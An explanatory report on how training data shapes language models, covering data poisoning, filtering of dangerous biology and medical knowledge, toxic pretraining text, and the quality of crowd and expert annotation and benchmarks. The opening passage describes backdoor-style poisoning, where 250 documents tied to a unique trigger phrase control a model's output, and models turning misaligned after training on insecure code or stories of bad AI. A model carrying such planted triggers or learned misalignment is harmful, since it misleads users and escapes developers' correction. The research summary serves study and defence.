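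The two results are easier to reconcile if we count only the examples that bear on the same situation. Mohri and colleagues picture a large model as a weighted vote among similar training examples. If 250 documents give Copenhagen as the capital of France and 100,000 give Paris, the false documents have about 0.25% of the votes, and more web text will reduce their share. If the 250 documents instead contain a phrase that occurs nowhere else, they have all the votes on what follows it. Another trillion tokens of clean text won't change that, because that text doesn't contain the phrase.

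The secure code that Wang and colleagues mixed into their dataset competed with the insecure code because both answered the same kind of request. The stories of good AI probably had so much influence at 1% because little other text describes an AI facing that kind of choice and explains why it chose well. Shuffled documents have little influence because they provide little support for any particular wrong answer.

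The balance of examples for and against a behaviour doesn't explain everything. Training on insecure code changed what the model said about humanity, although no example in the dataset mentioned the subject. This seems to require a more general pattern that the model had already learned, such as that of the villains in its pretraining data. It is therefore more useful for developers to ask what a batch of data consistently rewards or demonstrates, and which other data contradicts it, than what percentage of the total is bad.

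### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can try to remove an unwanted part of the data if nothing else in the data outweighs it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused on open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it and undo safety training that only taught it to refuse.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the list had caught, but only in the final stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

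The tests used fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately, without comparing the options. Their scores on tests of general ability changed little, and the researchers saw no decline outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best existing post-training methods.

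Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it gets elsewhere. When the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, but this added no clear protection and often raised their scores, possibly because any text on the subject made them better at guessing. A filter that drops 8% of all documents may also remove useful material that the standard tests don't cover.

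Removing only the unwanted words, rather than whole documents, preserves more useful training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects, while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked individual tokens as medical, and the training procedure either ignored them or replaced them with a placeholder. An article on hydroponic farming can then keep its account of water use and lose only a passing mention of salmonella.

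For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens made training about 7,000 times less efficient on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made it only about 30 times less efficient. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

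A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. One model trained on filtered data described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The model trained on data with replaced tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

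### Keeping some toxic text

Removing insults and hate speech from training data can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a clean web dataset, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 100.

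The model with 10% forum text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, as expected, but less toxic after it. The table gives average toxicity on prompts that mention various social groups. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, and preference training trains the model directly on comparisons between answers.

| Treatment | No forum text | 10% forum text |
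|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The researchers think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing it also damages those. They think more examples make the representation more distinct and therefore easier to suppress. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained on the forum data. Weak steering did very little harm to this model's general prediction (its loss was 2.65, compared with 2.63 for the clean model under the same steering).

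Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI was the most misaligned of the four after pretraining, but after later training it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because the stories made the unwanted behaviour easier to identify and correct.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why removing data works for dangerous biology but not for toxicity. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model can't reconstruct it without them. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from ordinary text even after filtering. They also tested another team's models, which had been trained from the start on data free of toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered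 models.

The same distinction may explain why token filtering made refusals easier to teach. A model can learn to refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences mostly use familiar words, so the model has to learn what makes them toxic.

These results don't show that developers should raise the share of abuse in their data to 10%. With steering, toxicity began to rise again above that level, and the forum text barely improved the results of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Li and colleagues, who used small models trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, recommend that developers find the right amount by experiment. Such an experiment should measure toxicity after all later training, because a model that is more toxic than another before that training can be less toxic after it.

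## How low-cost annotation works and where it fails

To train a model to recognise toxic comments, a developer usually needs people to read comments and mark the toxic ones. Commodity annotation splits this work into small, cheap tasks that need no special knowledge, so thousands of interchangeable workers can share them. Because workers make mistakes, each item usually goes to several people, and their answers are combined. This works better when they make different mistakes than when they make the same ones.

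### A labelling job from start to finish

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions*, a Google dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. They began with guidelines that defined each emotion and gave a few example comments. After two pilot rounds, with 3,000 and 2,000 comments, they dropped categories that annotators rarely chose or couldn't agree on, such as boredom and doubt. The final set had 27 emotions and a "neutral" label.

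They then split the work into single comments of 3 to 30 words. Annotators saw each comment on its own, without its author or the name of the forum. This makes each task quick but removes information a reader on Reddit would have.

For this job, 82 native English speakers from India did the labelling. Other clients recruit on open marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people with an account can choose their own tasks. A client there can restrict a task to workers whose previous clients accepted most of their work, or who pass a short test. Many clients also mix in questions with known answers to catch people who click at random.

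Three annotators labelled each comment, and two more joined them if the first three had no emotion in common. They could choose several emotions, or "neutral" if they weren't sure of any. To train and test models, Demszky and colleagues kept only labels that at least two annotators had chosen. Of the 58,009 comments, 94% had such a label, but only 31% had one that three or more annotators had chosen.

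### What a majority vote can fix

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose five workers judge whether a restaurant review is positive or negative, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three workers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. If the review is sarcastic and each worker has only a 40% chance of reading it correctly, the same calculation gives the majority vote a 32% chance of being correct. That is worse than a single worker's chance, and hiring more workers lowers it further.

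| Workers per item | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

A real dataset contains both kinds of item. If 10% of the reviews are sarcastic, a single worker labels 67% of the dataset correctly, and sarcastic reviews account for 18% of the errors. With 25 workers per review, accuracy rises to 90%, but sarcastic reviews account for about 84% of the errors. A model trained on the 25-worker labels sees far fewer errors overall but learns the wrong answer about sarcasm more consistently.

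The calculation also assumes that the workers judge independently. If all five copy their answer from the same source, the majority vote is only as reliable as that source.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each worker's reliability without knowing the right answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate how often each worker is right. It then recalculates the answers, giving reliable workers more weight, and uses the new answers to update the reliability estimates. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

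Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, give the voting rule for a yes-or-no question:

log-odds of "yes" = sum over workers of log [P(vote | yes) / P(vote | no)] + log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Each worker's term compares how likely that vote would be if the true answer were "yes" with how likely it would be if the answer were "no". The last term reflects how common each answer is overall. If a worker is equally accurate on both kinds of item, the weight of their vote is log [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]. This is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. So if one 90% worker says "yes" and two 60% workers say "no", the probability that the answer is "yes" is 80%, assuming both answers are equally common.

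The full rule can also correct for a worker's habits. Suppose a worker marks 95% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones as positive. A "positive" from this worker multiplies the odds that the review is positive by only 1.6, while a "negative" multiplies the odds that it is negative by 8.

None of this helps if most workers share a mistake. The provisional answers will contain it too, and the one annotator who recognises sarcasm will look unreliable because she disagrees with the others. Snow and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating reliability from items that experts had already labelled, though this requires paying for the expert labels. Their method raised accuracy over simple majority voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

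### The evidence for cheap labels

Snow and colleagues provided the classic evidence that cheap labels can be good enough. They collected ten answers per item on Mechanical Turk for five language tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or about an eighth of a cent each.

In the most detailed comparison, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each set of ratings correlated with the experts' average. A single worker did worse than a single expert, but the average of four workers did about as well. The number of workers needed ranged from two for sadness to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten were not quite enough. Averaging four experts would also have beaten using one, but four workers' ratings of a headline on all seven scales cost less than a cent.

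On some tasks, the workers were very accurate. In one, they decided whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the President of the United States. The majority answer differed from the expert label in only one of 177 passages. In that case the expert label was wrong, because it identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

Another experiment, which trained models on the headline ratings, is weaker evidence. Models trained on one set of workers' ratings beat models trained on one expert's ratings on five of the seven scales, perhaps because several workers had contributed to each set and their personal biases partly cancelled out. But both kinds of model were poor, with average correlations of only 0.14 and 0.12 with the experts' ratings.

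Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that untrained people could learn quickly, with multiple-choice or numerical answers. Their results are therefore good evidence for buying several cheap labels when the average reader understands the material, but they provide little evidence about cases where most readers would choose the wrong label.

### Agreement is not accuracy

When no expert labels are available, developers often check quality by measuring how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading if one answer is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of comments as toxic. Even if they choose at random, they will agree on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

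κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If these annotators agree on 91% of comments, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, so their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In GoEmotions, kappa ranged from 0.095 for grief to 0.749 for gratitude, and was below 0.4 for 23 of the 27 emotions. The guidelines probably explain part of the low agreement. They defined anger as a "strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism" and annoyance as "mild anger, irritation", but gave no rule for telling them apart, so two people who understand a comment the same way can easily choose different labels.

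High agreement can also hide a shared misunderstanding, as with the sarcastic reviews. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, argues that such misunderstandings badly damaged GoEmotions. It asked its own annotators whether the labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and they found strong errors in 308 (The Next Web, 2022).

Random sampling adds only about three percentage points of uncertainty to this figure, but the judgments behind it are harder to assess. Surge AI was criticising a competitor's methods, and its annotators judged existing labels instead of labelling the comments afresh, which may have made the annotators stricter. Still, the labels in its examples are hard to defend, such as "love" for "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." and "annoyance" for "hell yeah my brother". In *Agree not to Disagree*, the blogger koaning also uses GoEmotions as his standard example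 of a dataset that people shouldn't trust blindly.

Surge AI blames Google for using annotators unfamiliar with American slang and politics. Demszky and colleagues had cited research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions, but that research was about tone of voice, so it is weak evidence that the annotators would understand Reddit jokes. Still, most Americans would misread some of the mislabelled comments too. One says that a man's "traps" hide the sun, which makes sense only if the reader knows that it comes from a bodybuilding forum and refers to his trapezius muscles. Showing annotators the name of the forum would have been the cheapest way to prevent that mistake.

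### Errors in standard test sets

Labelling errors also occur in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They trained a model on each dataset and flagged the labels that its predictions most strongly contradicted. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, except in two very large sets, where only a random sample of the flagged items was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

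On average, about half of the flagged labels failed this check, so the error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, the rate was 5.8%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the model hadn't flagged.

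Low-paid annotators are not solely to blame for these errors. Datasets collected with more automation generally had more errors, and the workers who confirmed the errors were themselves low-paid. Northcutt and colleagues also conclude that most of the errors are systematic. For example, a tiger is much more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player.

These patterns affect large models more than small ones. On the mislabelled images, larger networks were better at predicting the original, wrong labels and worse at predicting the corrected ones. Correcting the test sets didn't change the overall ranking of models. But on ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled images would be enough for a smaller network to beat a larger one on the corrected labels.

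### Pay and working conditions

The way annotators are paid can make careful work irrational, even for capable workers. Suppose a task pays two cents per comment. A worker who spends 10 seconds on each comment earns $7.20 an hour, while one who takes 30 seconds because they look up unfamiliar slang earns $2.40. Speed targets also discourage care if workers who miss them lose access to the job. If the client scores workers by how often they agree with the majority, the safest answer is the one that other hurried workers are likely to give, even when the worker knows it is wrong.

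Actual rates can be far lower. For one of their tasks, Snow and colleagues paid two cents for a set of thirty judgments, so a worker who finished the set in two minutes earned 60 cents an hour. The news agency AFP reports that Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours, though these are presumably extreme cases. AFP also cites an investigation by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who found that most labellers are between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. Workers complained of eyesight and back problems, anxiety and depression. Specialists on another Scale AI platform, Outlier, could earn $30 to $50 an hour.

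Clients also sometimes pay for useless work. According to Futurism, internal documents show that between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a Scale AI project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and many of them were still paid. Scale AI had meant to staff the project with experts, but it still needed to check the work.

A client may not know who is annotating its data. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group in which a man with a Kenyan phone number offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Someone who buys such an account can take jobs that the platform would not otherwise offer them. A client who asks for Americans because they know American slang may therefore get answers from someone who doesn't know it but is using an American's account.

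### Annotators who use AI

Workers paid by the task have a reason to let a chatbot do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and checked its results against a record of what workers typed and pasted. They estimated that 33–46% of the summaries involved a language model. The study had only 46 summaries from 44 workers, so the 95% intervals for the 33% and 46% estimates are wide, together running from 20% to 61%. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate at around 30%.

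Newer measurements of AI use by survey participants vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting they had used AI. Each group had about 50 people, all with approval rates above 98%, so requiring a high approval rate did not keep these participants out.

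Pay doesn't explain this gap, because both groups earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. The people on the two platforms probably differ. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and people are more tempted to use a chatbot for a survey with written answers than for a task that takes one click. The 83.7% figure is better treated as a warning about Mechanical Turk than as an estimate for annotation in general.

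Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 100 of whom had paid crowd workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Most of the 44 excluded at least some of these answers, but six said they had kept some without any special treatment.

Some people paid to judge chatbots' answers have also used AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had been dismissed from OpenAI projects for doing so. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a summary of his report, quotes another contractor, who has trained models for several companies and admits to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Some OpenAI assignments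 reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, so better pay alone may not ensure careful work.

Job insecurity may matter as much as low pay. HuffPost Greece retells New Scientist interviews in which one annotator complained that projects end without warning. Another, terrified of losing her income, began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines and later let it do most of the work.

AI answers are often good, but they resemble one another. When Xu and Malkin asked participants for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users said it was a sphere or spherical, while most other people said it was round or a circle. "Sphere" is arguably the better answer, but if five workers consult the same chatbot, the client pays five times for one opinion. The Dawid–Skene method may even rate these workers as the most reliable, because they agree so often.

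Countermeasures reduce workers' use of AI but don't eliminate it. In the 2023 follow-up, asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to paste text cut the estimated rate of AI use by about half, but summaries by workers who had been asked not to use it contained fewer of the important keywords. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

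AI use is harder to detect in multiple-choice labels than in written answers because the labels have no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clients label the items with AI themselves, then look for agreement between workers that the AI labels don't explain. Two workers who differ from the AI in the same way on the same items have probably read them, while workers whose answers match only where both match the AI may not have.

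### When annotators are right to disagree

Some disagreement isn't error. Suppose 30% of readers find a certain joke insulting and 70% don't. By majority vote, a panel of five random readers will call it harmless 84% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so 98% of the time. The same voting that removed careless mistakes from the restaurant reviews now removes a view that almost a third of readers hold. The Dawid–Skene method has this weakness too, because it assumes that every item has one true label and treats people who often dissent as unreliable.

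GoEmotions removed labels that only one annotator had chosen. If one of three annotators read a comment as sad and the other two saw only disappointment, the training labels kept the disappointment and dropped the sadness. Whether the lone annotator made a mistake or noticed something the others missed, a model trained on the filtered labels can't learn from it.

Even many of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found had no single label that workers agreed was correct. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed their check, fewer than half (1,428) had a replacement that most workers supported. For 597, most workers thought that both the original label and the suggested one were correct, as when a photograph shows two objects. For another 598, no answer had a majority, and for the remaining 293, most workers rejected both labels.

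AI assistance can also hide disagreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks with several plausible answers. Seeing a language model's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and they often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models tested against these labels scored significantly higher, at least partly because people had moved towards the AI's answers.

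A developer can often tell error from disagreement by adding the missing context to a sample of disputed items and asking annotators again. If they now agree, the original task was probably unclear. If they remain divided and can give sensible reasons, the developer can keep the whole distribution of answers and train a model to predict, for example, that 30% of readers will be offended. This costs more than a majority vote, because estimating a share takes many more answers than finding the most common one. With five annotators, a true share of 30% will appear as 0% or 20% more than half the time.

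## What expert annotation adds and what it costs

Most people can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, even if they miss some sarcasm, but few can tell whether a chatbot has suggested a safe dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. A wrong answer may be as clear and confident as the right one and differ from it by a single number. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave imitation models high marks for sounding like ChatGPT, even though the imitation training had not added to the models' knowledge.

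Developers therefore also pay for expert annotation, done by people with professional or specialist knowledge of the material. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to see, and fewer people are qualified to find them.

### Experts and skilled outsiders

GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023, shows that general ability and a search engine are a poor substitute for specialist knowledge. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, experts with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Skilled people from outside the field could search the web for half an hour or more, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

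Asking more outsiders is an expensive way to close this gap. If each outsider had a 34% chance of choosing the right option on every question, and the wrong answers split evenly among the other three options, it would take about 30 outsiders for their most popular answer to be right as often as one expert's. If outsiders tended to share a mistake, as with the sarcastic reviews, adding more of them would not close the gap.

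The gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller in ordinary annotation, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer. In GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which developers usually report scores, the gap is partly a result of how the questions were selected. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, a question qualified only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did.

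Models now outscore both groups. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* reports 69.7% for experts on the same subset. Some questions may have leaked into training data since 2023, so the model's score could be inflated. But if we take both figures at face value and assume independent errors, the model is right about 11 out of 12 times when only one of the two is right. An expert who marks the model wrong whenever its answer differs from their own would therefore be a poor annotator, so experts have to check its reasoning, which takes longer.

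AI assistance may help with this. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks with an unreliable chatbot and did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without help. But annotators may simply adopt the AI's suggestions, as many did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### What experts produce

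Experts still write worked answers for fine-tuning and choose the better of two answers. They also write critiques that explain what is wrong with an answer, test problems with solutions, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. A newer product is the simulated task, or reinforcement-learning environment. A specialist might design a mock accounting office with invoices, emails and a spreadsheet, and checks for whether an AI agent has closed the books correctly. According to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, Surge AI was marketing these environments as its biggest product by August 2026.

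Rubrics and simulated tasks are attractive because developers can reuse them. A doctor who earns $100 an hour and takes two minutes to grade an answer costs about $33,000 for 10,000 answers. If she instead spends two hours writing a rubric, and a model applies it to the same answers, her work costs $200. But if she makes a mistake in the rubric, the model will repeat it 10,000 times.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large public example of expert rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value. For a user with chest pain, a rubric might award points for advising an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting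 rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then decides which criteria an answer meets. AI models wrote most of the conversations, so the physicians contributed their expertise mainly through the grading criteria.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built *PRBench*, a similar benchmark for law and finance. Their 182 experts wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. The experts based the tasks on their own work or on what clients ask them.

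Each expert wrote a question, sometimes over several turns with a chatbot, and then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to be a true-or-false statement about one thing and include all the information needed to apply it. The expert gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with 8 or more for points an answer would fail without and 1 to 3 for useful extras. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules.

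### How far experts agree

At the end of data collection for PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Experts agreed much less about whether an answer met a criterion. For 101 tasks, two experts and three AI models each graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa. The expert's figure is agreement with the other expert, and each model's figure is its average agreement with the two experts.

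| Grader | Kappa | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.589 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 89% |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 85% |

The last column is a rough estimate. Suppose that every criterion has a right answer, that half the criteria are met, and that graders make mistakes independently. If an expert is right with probability a and another grader with probability m, their expected kappa is

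κ = (2a − 1) × (2m − 1)

If two experts are equally good, a kappa of 0.589 between them implies that each is right about 88% of the time. A perfect grader would reach a kappa of only about 0.77 against them, because the experts make mistakes. So on these assumptions, the two best models are about as accurate as one expert and well short of perfect. The estimate would be too high if the graders share misunderstandings. Graders may also disagree because a criterion has no single right answer.

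Physicians agreed less on HealthBench, where OpenAI had 186 of them judge whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria, usually with two physicians per case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.37.

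Replacing the unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria for another 15.8%. The remaining 82% comes from the particular case or from inconsistency that the data can't explain. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

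Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Perhaps physicians can agree that a good answer should acknowledge unsettled evidence, but may each imagine a different patient when they don't know the patient's age. Unclear conversations explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, so rewriting them would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

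An expert's label is better evidence than most people's guesses, but a developer shouldn't treat one expert's judgment as the truth. Combining labels from several independent experts can reduce random errors, as a majority vote does with cheaper annotators, but each additional expert costs far more.

### Standards that are hard to write down

Experts may also be inconsistent with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. All three shares are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. No score moved by more than a point, which suggests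 that the experts had a fairly stable view and were unsure how to express it as a number.

The researchers then tried to get a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict each expert's exact scores. Without any examples, it was right 16% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on a few of the expert's own scores raised this to 33%. Model editing, which makes targeted changes to the model's parameters, reached 29% when the researchers provided examples and a description of the expert's professional background.

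Lin and colleagues expected the expert's own account of how they scored proposals to help as well, but adding it to the description made predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The researchers suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. The experts also wrote their accounts after scoring the proposals, so some may have described standards they hadn't used.

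Across the editing experiments, the model matched 36% of the scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would do better than 4%, so the small model probably used the scale in a skewed way. The study is better evidence that written criteria can miss something than that expert judgment can't be learned.

Edwin Chen, the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, argues more broadly that work can meet written criteria and still be bad. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, a 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he uses the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A terrible poem can have eight lines and mention the moon, while a better one might be a haiku, which doesn't have eight lines. Chen wants poems with subtle imagery that surprise and move the reader, and he thinks companies misunderstand quality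 if they believe they can get it by hiring more people.

He compares Surge's task to web search, which has to remove spam and find the best pages. Most of the quality checks described so far, such as test questions with known answers, only filter out bad work. To find the best workers, Surge says it records thousands of signals, including keystrokes and speed, and trains models on workers' output to see whether the models improve.

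Chen sells expensive data, so he has an interest in persuading developers that cheap data isn't good enough. His example is still convincing, within limits. A checklist sets a minimum standard, and a model trained only to meet it isn't rewarded for exceeding it. The example doesn't show that Surge's workers write better poems, or that experts would agree on which poems are better. Surge also sells rubrics, so he presumably objects only to shallow checklists. The test he describes, in which a company trains a model on someone's work and measures the improvement, would be much better evidence than the poem if companies published the results.

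### Errors in specialist-made tests

Experts who write test problems make mistakes too, even when the answers are objective. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that software developers had already screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because models usually solve them.

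Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of a test's 100 problems have wrong official answers, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. A model that can solve 60% of problems will fail about 43, and those 5 problems will make up 12% of its failures. A model that can solve 98% will fail about 7, and the same 5 will make up 72%. Auditing the problems that the best models keep failing is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but developers can do this only once models are good enough.

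Chen told Lenny's Podcast that he doesn't trust benchmarks at all, partly because so many contain wrong answers. The two audits support his complaint, but they also suggest that specialists' work needs further checks. Errors do more harm when a developer trains a model on the same kind of task, because a flawed test then teaches the model to avoid a correct solution.

### Can models replace the experts?

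If model judges agree with experts as much as experts agree with each other, a developer may wonder whether it still needs the experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six models' labels with experts' labels on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The models received the same written guidelines that the experts had used.

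The best of the four ordinary models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 68.7%. It scored 86.5% on contracts but only 47% on another legal task. Prompting the models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores slightly, and two models built for long reasoning did only a little better. Results improved when three models compared their labels and reasons, then labelled the item again. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, even when the other models were right.

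Tseng and colleagues conclude that there was a notable gap between models and experts. But they measured models against labels that groups of experts had agreed on, and didn't report how often one expert working alone would match those labels. Results from PRBench and HealthBench suggest that this rate may be well below 100%. They also didn't test non-experts, and the models they tested are now well behind the best available.

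*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence. The researchers took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. For each question, physicians in the relevant specialty compared answers from two of four systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) without knowing which system had written which. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons and rated each on five measures, including accuracy and usefulness. The researchers then had the three general models judge the same comparisons.

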